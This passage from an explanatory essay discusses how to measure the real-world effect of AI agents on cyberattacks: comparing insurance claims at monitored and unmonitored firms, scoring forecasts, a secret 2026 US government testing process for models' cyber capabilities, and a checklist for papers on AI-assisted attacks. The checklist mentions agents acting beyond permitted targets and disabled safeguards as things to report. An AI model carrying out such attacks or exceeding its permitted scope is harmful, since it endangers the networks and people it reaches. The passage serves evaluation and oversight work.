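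"More attacks" is too vague to be a useful prediction, because attacks might increase for many reasons. A better one would follow from something specific in the test. If an agent usually succeeds on unmonitored networks but rarely on monitored ones, then losses should rise faster at companies without monitoring once attackers start using it:

Estimated effect = change at unmonitored companies − change at monitored companies

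Suppose that ransomware insurance claims rise from 10 to 15 a year per 1,000 unmonitored companies, and from 6 to 7 per 1,000 monitored ones. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of four extra claims a year per 1,000 companies. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as the arrest of a large gang, but not those that affect one group more. For example, unmonitored companies may also be slower to install updates, and gangs may move to them because monitored ones have become too difficult to attack.

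The prediction needs a probability and a deadline, because otherwise its supporters can always say that attackers have not caught up yet. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that new flaws keep appearing while others get repaired, so the same score may mean something different two years later. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

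A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A tester who gives a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One forecast proves very little, but 50 would make it fairly clear whether the tester had learned anything from the benchmark.

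The data for this exist, but different organisations hold them. AI developers have records of what attackers asked their models to do. Insurers know what an attack cost, and the firms that investigate break-ins know how the attacker got in and whether an alarm went off. The police have complaints. Victims may not want any of this shared, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Some comparisons would need only aggregate figures, though. Insurers could publish the number of claims per 1,000 customers with and without monitoring, without identifying any victim. Linking a particular loss to a particular model would require much more sensitive records, and an organisation that all sides trusted to hold them.

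Current American plans would provide only part of this. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, but the clearinghouse is meant to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, not to collect data on losses. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents, but researchers would need the data too.

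### The American testing process

The same order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

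The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The measures used in the tests were also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) wrote that which models it covered was still an open question.

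The government had already influenced releases by then. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The think tank concludes that the process is voluntary "in name only", although the order itself rules out compulsory licensing.

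Keeping the official test's tasks secret is defensible for the same reasons that Irregular keeps its scenarios private, but secrecy about the test's conditions is harder to defend. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test has defenders, how much computing a model may use, or whether the model starts inside the network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that the tests be assessed by federally funded research centres, such as one that MITRE runs, because they have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the attack tests classified but adding a public test of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the process applies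 to them.

Other governments are building their own capacity to test models. Britain's AISI publishes many of its results, and Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, as LawAI reports.

### What a paper should report

Most of what readers need in order to judge severity costs little to write down. Nie and colleagues add that success on a task does not show whether an agent stayed within its permitted scope or used a practical amount of time and money. A paper on AI-assisted attacks should therefore state:

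- the exact model and scaffold, and whether the model's safeguards were on
- what the agent had at the start, such as a description of the flaw, a password or a foothold in the network
- whether someone had planted a route, and whether the model could have seen the solution before
- which defences were running, when the first alarm went off, and who could respond
- the number of attempts, including failed and discarded ones, and the range of uncertainty
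- the limits on time, tokens and money, and whether the agent was still making progress when it reached them
- any help from a person during the attack
- how people without AI and properly configured ordinary tools did on the same task
- what the agent took, changed or broke, including anything outside the permitted targets
- what the result implies about real attacks, by what date, and which evidence would prove that wrong
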